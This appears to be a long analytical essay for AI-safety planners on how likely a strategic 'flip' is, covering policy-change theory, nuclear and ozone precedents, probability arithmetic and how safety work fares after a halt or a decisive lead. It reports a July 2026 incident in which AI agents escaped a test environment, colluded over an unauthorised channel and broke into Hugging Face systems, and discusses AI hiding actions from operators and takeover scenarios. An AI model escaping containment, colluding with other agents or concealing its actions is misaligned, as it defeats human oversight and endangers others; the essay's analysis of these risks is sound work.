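They measure this with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, counted in standard deviations. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Suppose that 190 out of 200 budgets change by 2% and the other ten by 50%, with as many cuts as increases. The standard deviation is then 11.3% and the kurtosis is about 19. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium. They argue that politicians can attend to only a few issues at once, so neglected problems pile up and the correction is large when politicians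 turn to them.

In 2003 Jones and two colleagues found that the pattern is more extreme in institutions where it is harder to act. Election results and congressional hearings change fairly smoothly, laws less so, and budgets most abruptly. After a shock we should therefore expect speeches and hearings first, then either no binding rule or a big one. If no new laws have passed a few months after a warning shot, that is only weak evidence that none will. But the theory doesn't predict when a large change will happen or in which direction, so a planner can't use it to conclude that pressure is building in a particular case.

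A political shift can also begin before the event credited with causing it. Baumgartner and Jones classified the titles of magazine articles on nuclear power as favourable or hostile, and found that the tone had turned hostile years before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. By the time of the accident, US power companies had almost stopped ordering reactors.

### Hiroshima and the ozone hole

The atomic bombs of August 1945 were a far greater shock than any AI incident so far. Ten months later Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. A new authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. No state could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked.

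The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any system of control. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect against Soviet opposition. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan for international control. Hiroshima made control seem urgent to many Americans, but it led Stalin to speed up his bomb programme within weeks. He also faced the problem of the lagging state in Roussel and colleagues' model. He would have had to open his country to inspectors and stop his programme while the United States still had its bombs, trusting it to give them up later.

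The Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had a much better result. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In March 1985 twenty countries and the European Community signed a framework treaty in Vienna that committed them to little beyond research and further talks. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica two months later. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely.

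The ozone hole raised public concern, but diplomats had started negotiating before anyone knew about it. They kept it out of the bargaining in 1987 because scientists had not yet established its cause. The talks succeeded for other reasons. A small number of companies made nearly all CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. It also started with a moderate cut in CFCs that governments could tighten at later meetings.

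Advanced AI resembles CFCs in that few companies design and make the necessary chips. It is closer to the atomic bomb in that states expect military power from it. Unlike the makers of CFCs, a company that gives up superintelligence has no equally profitable substitute to sell. A planner who cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent should therefore say what AI companies would sell instead. Narrow AI products might be enough if they earned enough, but investors are currently funding work on much more than narrow AI.

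### The breach and the response in September

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents left the isolated environment where the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack these systems. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had taken part in the intrusion.

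The breach fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well, but it injured nobody and did little economic damage, so no group of victims formed to demand action. Its effect depended on people who could imagine a worse breach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

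In the essay, published in mid-September, he wrote that he wanted to slow down because of the breach and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. Calls for a pause had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian governments.

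Pressure also came from the companies' own staff. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for voluntary slowdowns on 6 September. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and his public post about it, with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's call, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would protect the public from some misuse but would not address accidents inside the companies, where the July breach began.

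Neither superpower welcomed the idea. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Some critics of the industry also distrusted it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the danger worse but objected to letting the companies regulate themselves. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slowdown.

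OpenAI paused training later that month. It also dropped the release of a GPT-6 Astra successor that had done worse in safety tests. The companies acted within about ten weeks of the breach, faster than any legislature could have.

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House also announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Four days later, six companies signed the White House accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It provides for internal and external auditors, but Trump described his approach as "self-policing".

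### November and the first days of December

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That is a remarkable share for a technical subject, but it could include both voters angry about electricity bills and voters who fear extinction.

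In Kingdon's terms, an election can open a policy window by itself, and this one changes who runs every committee. But the Democrats still need the votes of four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they need two-thirds of each house, which means 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

Later in November Trump and Xi met again at a summit in Shenzhen. The US broadcaster VOA reports that they agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, disclosed this in a television interview, and neither government put it in a written statement. The agreement extends an understanding from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the same summit Trump repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

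On 22 November Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they can monitor them better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* he suggests measuring that level by log-perplexity, among other things. To calculate it, researchers give a model a text it has not seen, note the probability p it assigned to each word or fragment that actually came next, and average −ln p over the text. A lower score means better predictions.

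| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct next fragment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The right-hand column gives the geometric mean, e^(−score), assuming natural logarithms. A model that produced groundbreaking mathematics improved on GPT-4 by seven percentage points, so choosing a safe limit in advance would be hard. Pachocki says that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

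The score also doesn't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning, and companies can't easily compare their results because they test on different texts, such as OpenAI's own internal code. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* observes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 did almost three years earlier. A limit based on this score alone would have missed most of the progress in between. Pachocki admits most of these weaknesses and wants to use several measures together, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he didn't name a first limit or a date.

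Both companies' leaders published proposals on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the whole frontier. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* adds that the government could block unsafe models, and that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Ten generations would then take at least 20 to 30 months, compared with 20 weeks under the 14-day rule that Anthropic is trying.

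Altman and Brockman propose agreed limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They complain that they paused in September "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that their plan gives governments no specific role and doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman would leave these decisions to an agreement between companies, whereas Amodei would leave them to the law.

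By 4 December Congress had several bills and drafts in circulation but had not agreed on which ideas to adopt, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Lawmakers had not settled whether a federal law should override state laws, the question that had held up oil-spill legislation before the *Exxon Valdez*.

### Scoring the sequence

Separating what people said, what they did voluntarily and what they now have to do makes it easier to judge whether all this amounts to a gameboard flip.

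| Kind of response | What happened | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Both Amodei essays, Pachocki's thresholds, the Altman–Brockman statement, the Shenzhen understanding | The people who made them |
| Voluntary acts | OpenAI's pause, Anthropic's delay, embedded evaluators, the White House accord, the US–China dialogue and incident channel | Any participant, by withdrawing |
| Binding rules | Limits on renting restricted chips to Chinese developers through data centres abroad, and a trade blacklist with seven more Asian companies | The US Commerce Department |

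The binding rules restrict exports and sales abroad, but not what American companies may train. They followed a scandal about Nvidia rather than the Hugging Face breach.

The sequence produces far less delay than the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic delays its next model by six weeks, which is 6–12% of that time. OpenAI's pause adds something, but the two delays can't simply be added together, because a company can catch up while its rival waits.

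The sequence of events most resembles a decisive political shift in its speed. Less than five months passed between the breach and the two proposals of 30 November, and in that time opinions that had been marginal in the industry became the public position of its leaders.

Most of these changes are easy to reverse. A company can end its pause whenever it likes, and either government can stop attending the dialogue. The election result is the most durable, since the new majorities will last for two years, but they still have to use that time to make rules.

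A researcher who was building tests for deception in June should probably still be doing so in December. Someone who lobbies Congress has more reason to change plans, because bills that had no chance under the old committee chairs may now get a hearing. For most planners, then, the breach and its aftermath were not a flip, though they may have made one more likely.

### Is a shift under way?

People who think a crisis would bring about a decisive shift can point to public opinion. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. A new group called Irreplaceable has begun a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s and costing at least a million dollars. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, expects the opposition to regulation to "break dramatically" once it breaks. Baumgartner and Jones's data contain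 many such breaks. Nat Purser, who works on US policy for an institute that promotes AI audits, is more optimistic about a federal law than she was a year ago, partly because the states are passing their own laws.

The companies' change of position matters too. DuPont's support helped make the Montreal Protocol possible, and OpenAI has a similar reason to want common rules, since it doesn't want to be the only company held back by caution. Some Republicans in Congress have joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI down.

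Those who think the race continues can point to Anthropic's finances. The company kept updating its top models during the autumn. Scripps News reports that it went public on 19 November and reached a value of $2 trillion that day. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade. About 80% of that is non-cancellable, so Anthropic would owe some $414 billion even if it paused. On those terms, it could afford a delay of six weeks, but probably not one of several years.

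Companies also do not fully carry out the voluntary measures. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic and OpenAI with admitting evaluators but says that neither gives them the full access it promised, because both companies have trade secrets to protect. Meanwhile, Pachocki thinks that AI could rapidly produce many fundamental advances in training as early as 2027, and that research on alignment and monitoring will probably not keep up.

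The evidence up to 4 December supports the second view about what developers are doing and the first view about what politicians are willing to discuss. Both can be true because an issue usually gets attention before the law changes. The best sign of a real shift would be a binding limit on what American companies do with models inside their own laboratories, passed over their objections or with Trump's signature. More essays, even alarming ones, would add little evidence of a shift.

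### The shock doesn't choose the policy

A crisis helps people who already have a proposal more often than it leads to the measure that would have prevented it, though planners tend to assume the latter. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, Congress gave money to schools and universities, which supporters of federal aid to education had sought for years. The launch also sped up the space race, and an AI incident that Americans blamed on China could have a similar effect on the race for superintelligence.

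The Nvidia scandal, which broke in late October, is a recent example. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties then tried to add chip export controls to the annual defence bill. They drew on bills already before Congress, including the Chip Security Act, which dates from May 2025. People were worried about chip smuggling before the scandal, but the scandal brought the bills' supporters more attention. Amodei also used the opportunity to endorse three of the bills in a November essay.

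Most of the proposals that followed the Hugging Face breach had also been made before it. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* suggested in 2023 that developers pause together whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. In June, Anthropic was already urging companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. The breach did change some details. For example, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking her existing FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits of AI that helps build new models.

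A planner is probably making this mistake if they can describe the future crisis in detail but can't name the bill, its sponsor or the officials who would carry it out. Suppose somebody expects that an attack by AI agents on hospital computers in 2027 would lead to a verified halt. Congress could turn to export controls, audits and incident reporting, which all have support in both parties, or to the Sanders–Casar ban, which has much less. MIRI has drafted a treaty, but no government has proposed it. Congress would most likely tighten export controls and require incident reporting. The tighter controls might even make China less willing to negotiate, so the attack could make a verified halt harder to reach.

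## Estimating how likely a flip is

No forecaster publishes the probability of a gameboard flip, so a planner has to estimate it from its possible causes. The planner first has to choose a time period, because a flip that is likely by 2060 can still be unlikely before a five-year grant ends. It then helps to check how often comparable changes have happened, because otherwise the estimate depends mostly on how persuasively someone describes each scenario.

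### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 technological trends, from the size of ships to the speed of transatlantic messages. It extrapolated each trend and calculated how many years early each new record arrived. For example, if a measure stands at 600 and has been growing by 2 a year, but reaches 800 five years later, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years. The investigation recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large.

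The 38 trends studied contained 88 jumps, 39 of them large, but many occurred in trends too patchy to show what to expect next. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and clearly out of line with the earlier trend. Twelve of the trends contained at least one such jump, and these jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year.

This rate doesn't transfer easily to AI. The researchers picked trends they expected to contain jumps, so they describe their figures as a loose upper bound. The chance of seeing a large jump also depends on how many trends one watches. At 0.1% a year, a single trend has a 0.5% chance of a large jump in five years, but someone watching twenty independent trends has nearly a 10% chance of seeing one. A planner can't learn from the study how many aspects of AI matter strategically.

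A jump isn't necessarily a flip, either. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles into the air, compared with a previous known record of about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Of the ten events, nuclear weapons clearly changed the best strategy for the great powers. Intercontinental missiles, which could deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York in 24 minutes instead of about 14 hours, probably did too.

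Nuclear weapons also show that the size of a jump depends on the choice of measure. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that over about a thousand years explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years if the earlier trend is drawn differently.

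It is unclear whether nuclear weapons made explosions cheaper. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The same energy from the early atomic bombs cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including development costs. These estimates are rough, and AI Impacts warns that the true price of conventional bombs may have been much higher, because the TNT figure covers only the explosive material. Anyone tracking the price of explosives might have missed the flip, which happened because one aircraft could now destroy a city.

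AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the measures people care about most improve smoothly because many people look for small improvements. Grace's results fit this idea. Trends in particular features of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. A broad index of AI capability may therefore rise smoothly while one ability that matters for strategy, such as hacking, jumps.

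The study included two AI trends, computer chess and image recognition, and neither jumped by ten years' worth of progress. Grace also noticed that growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a planner who sees a jump in AI should expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old trend.

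### Christiano and Yudkowsky on sudden progress

In 2018 Christiano proposed that takeoff, the arrival of very powerful AI, would count as gradual if world output doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He thought this was about 70% likely. His main argument was that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already have transformed the economy and given its owners large military advantages.

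Yudkowsky expects AI to have little economic effect before it suddenly kills everyone. He accepts that every powerful system will have a precursor, as an almost critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one, but he argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology has far less than 95% of the effect. His example is chimpanzees, which he estimates have at least 95% of the human brain's design but which don't get 10% of the way to the Moon.

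Christiano answers that AI companies, unlike evolution, are trying to make something useful, so they should find and sell the intermediate versions. Yudkowsky thinks this explains why AI's history might differ from that of apes, but not why it would be smooth. He also expects regulation and slow institutions to keep weaker AI from changing much. An AI that designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would hardly matter, because design is no longer what delays vaccines.

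Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a prediction they disagreed on that would be settled before any catastrophe. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. In early 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced systems that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

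If we trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally beforehand and take their figures as 8% and 16%, we should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, because he gave the event twice the probability. If no AI had succeeded, we should have trusted Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (0.92 ÷ 0.84). Christiano proposed this rule but agreed with critics that such a large update would be unreasonable, because neither man had thought carefully about the question. Readers also disagreed about whether the results met the exact terms.

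Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. The bet was also mainly about how soon AI would become good at mathematics, and an ability can arrive early even if it develops gradually.

### What has happened since

The record since 2021 gives some support to both sides. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes AI capability as growing steadily rather than suddenly, though very unevenly across tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* agrees that overall performance has improved steadily but adds that particular abilities can appear without warning. For example, language models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once users told them to work step by step.

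Progress that looks steady in hindsight can still surprise people and upset their plans. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which professional superforecasters underestimated future AI scores on two difficult benchmarks, and experts guessed even lower. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months of the benchmark's release in November 2024.

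World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so Christiano's test is still open. AI can now do a good deal of programming and mathematics but has not transformed the economy, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to what Christiano described. Christiano better predicted how AI's abilities would grow. Some people who expect a sudden takeoff admit that the smoothness of this growth has mildly surprised them, but they point out that the dispute was mostly about what happens once AI can do AI research by itself. Judging by the evidence about feedback so far, AI probably can't do that yet.

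*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests, with low confidence, that AI progress is more likely to level off before AGI, or to continue fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence, than to stop exactly at human level. Planners shouldn't be more confident in this judgement than the paper is.

### Why gradual progress can still cause a flip

Aeroplanes gradually gained speed and range after 1903, but ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Alcock and Brown did this in 1919, crossing about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record jumped in a single day after sixteen years of gradual improvement in planes.

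Missiles followed the same pattern. An unpowered projectile can only cross the Atlantic if it starts at about 7,000 knots, so the first missile to cross had to be far faster than any aircraft. Grace points out that someone following both trends could have predicted the jump.

AI could cross similar thresholds. Yudkowsky's example is an AI with hostile goals that gets better at hiding what it does from its operators. If it can hide only 95% of its actions, it has reason to behave well, because they would catch it. Once it can hide everything, that reason disappears, so a slight gain in ability may change its behaviour completely. Missile defence has a threshold too, since deterrence fails only once the shield is almost perfect.

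Economic growth can also seem sudden when its cause is gradual. A calculation in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that AI output triples every year. The table shows the results with human output fixed at 100.

| Year | Output from AI | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
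| 3 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 4 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between years 1 and 5, and would fully double with a little growth in human output, so this takeoff is gradual by Christiano's test. But in year 3 the economy is growing at 7%, a rate several countries have reached without AI, and three years later it doubles in a single year. A planner who waited for clear evidence in the growth figures would have about two years to respond.

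### What current forecasts measure

Most public forecasts are about when AGI will arrive, and they differ partly because forecasters define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, uses a demanding definition under which AI must outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

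In July 2026, the estimated arrival dates on Metaculus, a forecasting website where anyone can contribute, were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for AI that meets a stricter definition, which includes a robotics test. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares such forecasts for RAND, an American research organisation. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Rewording the same question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

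These forecasts give dates for AGI, not for a flip. AGI could arrive without changing the best plan, and a verified halt could change it before AGI exists. The dates mainly help a planner judge whether the technical route could open within the chosen period. That route will probably open by 2031 if the 2030 date is right, but probably not if the 2050 date is.

The AI Futures Project gives Plan A a 5–20% chance. This estimate is closer to what a planner needs because it is for a deliberate flip, although the project doesn't tie it to a five-year period.

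### From causes to a number

The rates in this example are illustrative. Suppose a planner considers the five years to December 2031 and identifies three routes to a flip. Each year there is a 3% chance that AI research runs away, accelerating so much that existing plans become useless. There is a 2% chance of a verified halt, and a 4% chance that a crisis changes politics decisively in some other way, for example because governments take over the leading AI companies. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one flip is

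1 − (0.97 × 0.98 × 0.96)^5 = 37%.

Adding the yearly rates would give 45%, which is too high because it counts futures with two flips twice. Halving each rate lowers the estimate to 20%, and doubling each raises it to 61%.

A developer would need a large lead to carry out a pivotal act, and would most likely get that lead from runaway research. The first route therefore already covers most futures with a pivotal act, so this section does not list pivotal acts as a fourth route.

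The planner can compare two of the rates with published forecasts. The METR forecasts of a tripling in the growth rate of effective compute work out to a chance of roughly 2% a year for superforecasters and 5% for experts. A 2% yearly chance of a halt is about 10% over five years, which is within the AI Futures Project's range for Plan A. The 4% rate for a crisis has the weakest support, because research on sudden policy change shows that such changes happen but not when they will happen.

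Real rates also change over time. If the yearly chance of runaway research rose steadily from 1% in the first year to 5% in the fifth, the total chance over the five years would still be 14%, but most of the risk would fall in the last two years.

Sarma and colleagues warn that very few AGI forecasts have reached their target dates, so nobody knows which methods work. People with similar training who look at the same data reach very different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for, rather than as precise figures. Few planners could honestly claim to know the three rates to within a factor of two, so in this example they should quote the 20% to 61% range along with the 37% estimate.

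### When one route affects another

Over five years, the three routes have chances of 14%, 10% and 18%. If these estimates are right, the chance that at least one occurs is between 18% and 42%, depending on how the routes are related. It is 18% if the two less likely routes occur only in futures where the most likely one does, and 42% if no two routes can occur together.

The total chance of a flip is lower if the routes share a common cause. Suppose the routes can open only if AI advances quickly, which has a 50% chance. If it does, the yearly rates are 6%, 4% and 8%, and if it doesn't, they are zero. The average rates are the same as before, but the total falls from 37% to 30% because the flips are concentrated in the futures where AI advances quickly.

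A halt may also prevent runaway research. This doesn't change the chance of at least one flip, since the halt is itself a flip, but it changes which flips occur. If the chance of a halt is 2% a year, the five-year chance of runaway research falls only slightly, from 14.1% to 13.6%. With a 20% annual chance of a halt, it would fall to about 10%.

The influence can run the other way too. For example, an AI project might nearly run out of control after three years, and frightened governments might become willing to negotiate. If the yearly chance of a halt then rises from 2% to 15%, the five-year total is 52%. If such a scare has a 20% chance of happening, the overall total is 40% instead of 37%. This correction is appropriate only if the original 2% didn't already account for such scares.

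A halt can even make a later runaway more likely. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out this argument, though its authors don't fully accept it. Computing power keeps accumulating while a moratorium stops large training runs, so AI could jump ahead when the moratorium ends. The arithmetic above counts a halt followed by a runaway as one future with at least one flip, but the planner would have to change strategy twice.

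### Good and bad flips

The 37% includes both flips that would help and flips that wouldn't. The planner in the example might judge that 10% of runaways, 80% of halts and 50% of political shifts would improve humanity's prospects. These shares are also illustrative. The table shows what they imply for 1,000 imagined five-year periods, counting only the first flip in each.

| First flip | Good | Bad | Total |
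|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway research | 12 | 110 | 122 |
| Verified halt | 66 | 16 | 82 |
| Other political shift | 82 | 81 | 163 |
| All routes | 160 | 207 | 367 |

The chance of a good flip is therefore 16%, and the chance of a bad one is 21%. Using the combined 37% as the chance of a rescue overstates it by more than a factor of two.

Some bad flips would also leave nobody alive to respond. If half of the bad runaways ended in immediate extinction, 55 of the 367 flips would be irrelevant to planning for the aftermath, though they would still matter a great deal in deciding how hard to work on prevention.

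### Adding up stories

Planners often overestimate the chance of a flip by listing vivid scenarios and adding up their probabilities without applying the four-part test to each. For example, a planner might list eight scenarios, give each a 5% chance over five years, and get a total of 40%.

| Scenario | Does it add to the total? |
|---|---|
| AI proves another famous conjecture | No, the best plan stays the same |
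| AI agents shut down a national payment system for a week | No, only a political response could be the flip |
| The leading companies announce a six-month pause | No, any of them can end it |
| The United States and China sign a treaty without inspections | No, neither side has enough reason to trust it |
| Inspectors confirm a halt in both countries | Yes |
| AI research makes ten years of progress in two | Yes |
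| One company uses that acceleration to pull three years ahead | No, the acceleration is already on the list |
| The same company disables its rivals' chips | No, for the same reason |

Two scenarios remain, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one is about 10%. The mistake is easy to detect because the total rises whenever somebody describes a scenario in more detail. In this list, describing the acceleration as three separate scenarios added ten percentage points to the total without making any event more likely.

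## What a flip would do to present safety work

A planner can't tell which projects to change from the probability of a flip alone. A verified halt and a runaway acceleration are both flips, but a project that becomes much more valuable after one may be useless after the other. The table compares these two outcomes with a decisive lead for one company or state, and with no flip.

| Safety work | Verified halt | One actor has a decisive lead | AI progress outruns oversight | No flip |
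|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Slow foundational work gains most | Useful if the leader can adopt it within its lead | Mainly makes AI's own safety research trustworthy | Improves each new model |
| Monitoring of deployed systems | Also looks for forbidden research | Matters most inside the leading project | Other AI systems must do most of it | Finds misuse and ordinary failures |
| Capability tests and company frameworks | Confirm what declared models can do | The leader marks its own work | Warnings come too late | Work if companies obey them |
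| Protection of model weights | Keeps the best models from outsiders | One theft can end the lead | Must be in place beforehand | Gains months at a time |
| Chip and data-centre oversight | Becomes the main safeguard | Shows rivals what the leader is doing | Offers a way to stop everything | Mostly export controls |
| National law | Opens data centres to inspectors | Restrains whoever controls the AI | Only existing powers help | Adds audits and reporting |
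| Public advocacy | Has to defend the halt | Targets the leader's staff and overseers | Can only press demands already known | Builds support over years |

### After a verified halt

After a halt, alignment researchers could start projects that take fifteen years. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) say the field might need decades before it could safely resume building more powerful AI. Researchers still couldn't train large new models, and a research ban like the one in MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit some of their experiments, because understanding AI better often helps people make it more capable. They also couldn't count on having decades. Astral Codex Ten favors finishing the work within a decade or two, before the agreement collapses or dangerous AI becomes cheap to train. A fifteen-year project should therefore produce usable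 results along the way.

A halt depends on inspectors knowing where chips are and what they are being used for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide this job into stopping violations at monitored sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They compared eight proposals and found that most attention goes to monitored sites, while the search for hidden chips is likely to fail first as training gets cheaper. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips. At the training speed assumed earlier for MIRI's treaty, a data centre of that size would reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in three days. One a tenth as large, which satellites might miss, would take a month.

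Sales records reveal more than satellites do. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the halt began. That search would be much easier if governments started a register of owners now.

People would keep using existing models, so developers would still have to monitor them for misuse and for signs that somebody was using a permitted model for forbidden research. Capability testers would have few new models to test before release, but inspectors would need the testers' skills to confirm that declared models can do no more than their owners claim. Developers would still have to guard the weights of their best models, since a stolen copy would give a country outside the agreement a head start.

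A treaty also needs national laws that let foreign inspectors into private data centres and let courts punish companies that cheat. Those who campaigned for the halt would then have to defend it, possibly for decades, against people who want the cures and profits it delays.

### When one actor has a decisive lead

Nobody outside could force a dominant leader to be careful, so its internal governance would become the main safeguard. Much would depend on who may give the AI orders, who can stop a training run, and whether staff can safely report broken rules. Barnett and Scher rate a race by the US government for control of global AI development as high-risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule, and low-risk only for misuse by outsiders.

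Outside alignment research would help only if the leading company could adopt it in time. *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap* summarises draft advice for the leader in Greenblatt's Plan C, where rivals are 1–12 months behind. The advice is that the company should keep improving its AI until the AI can automate both AI research and safety research. It should then pause, use most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy, and put the AI in charge of further development. It should keep some of the lead so that the AI has time to be careful too. A company eight months ahead might pause for six, which is too short for a safety method that needs two years of testing.

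This advice assumes unusually responsible leadership. Even then, the draft describes a takeover by misaligned AI as "arguably the most likely outcome", and predicts that real companies will act less reasonably. It also considers whether the leading company should stop, let others overtake it, and give them its safety research. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* lists the same option among the possible endings for an imaginary developer. A company that wants this option needs to agree on it with its directors and investors beforehand, because they will have strong reasons to refuse when the time comes.

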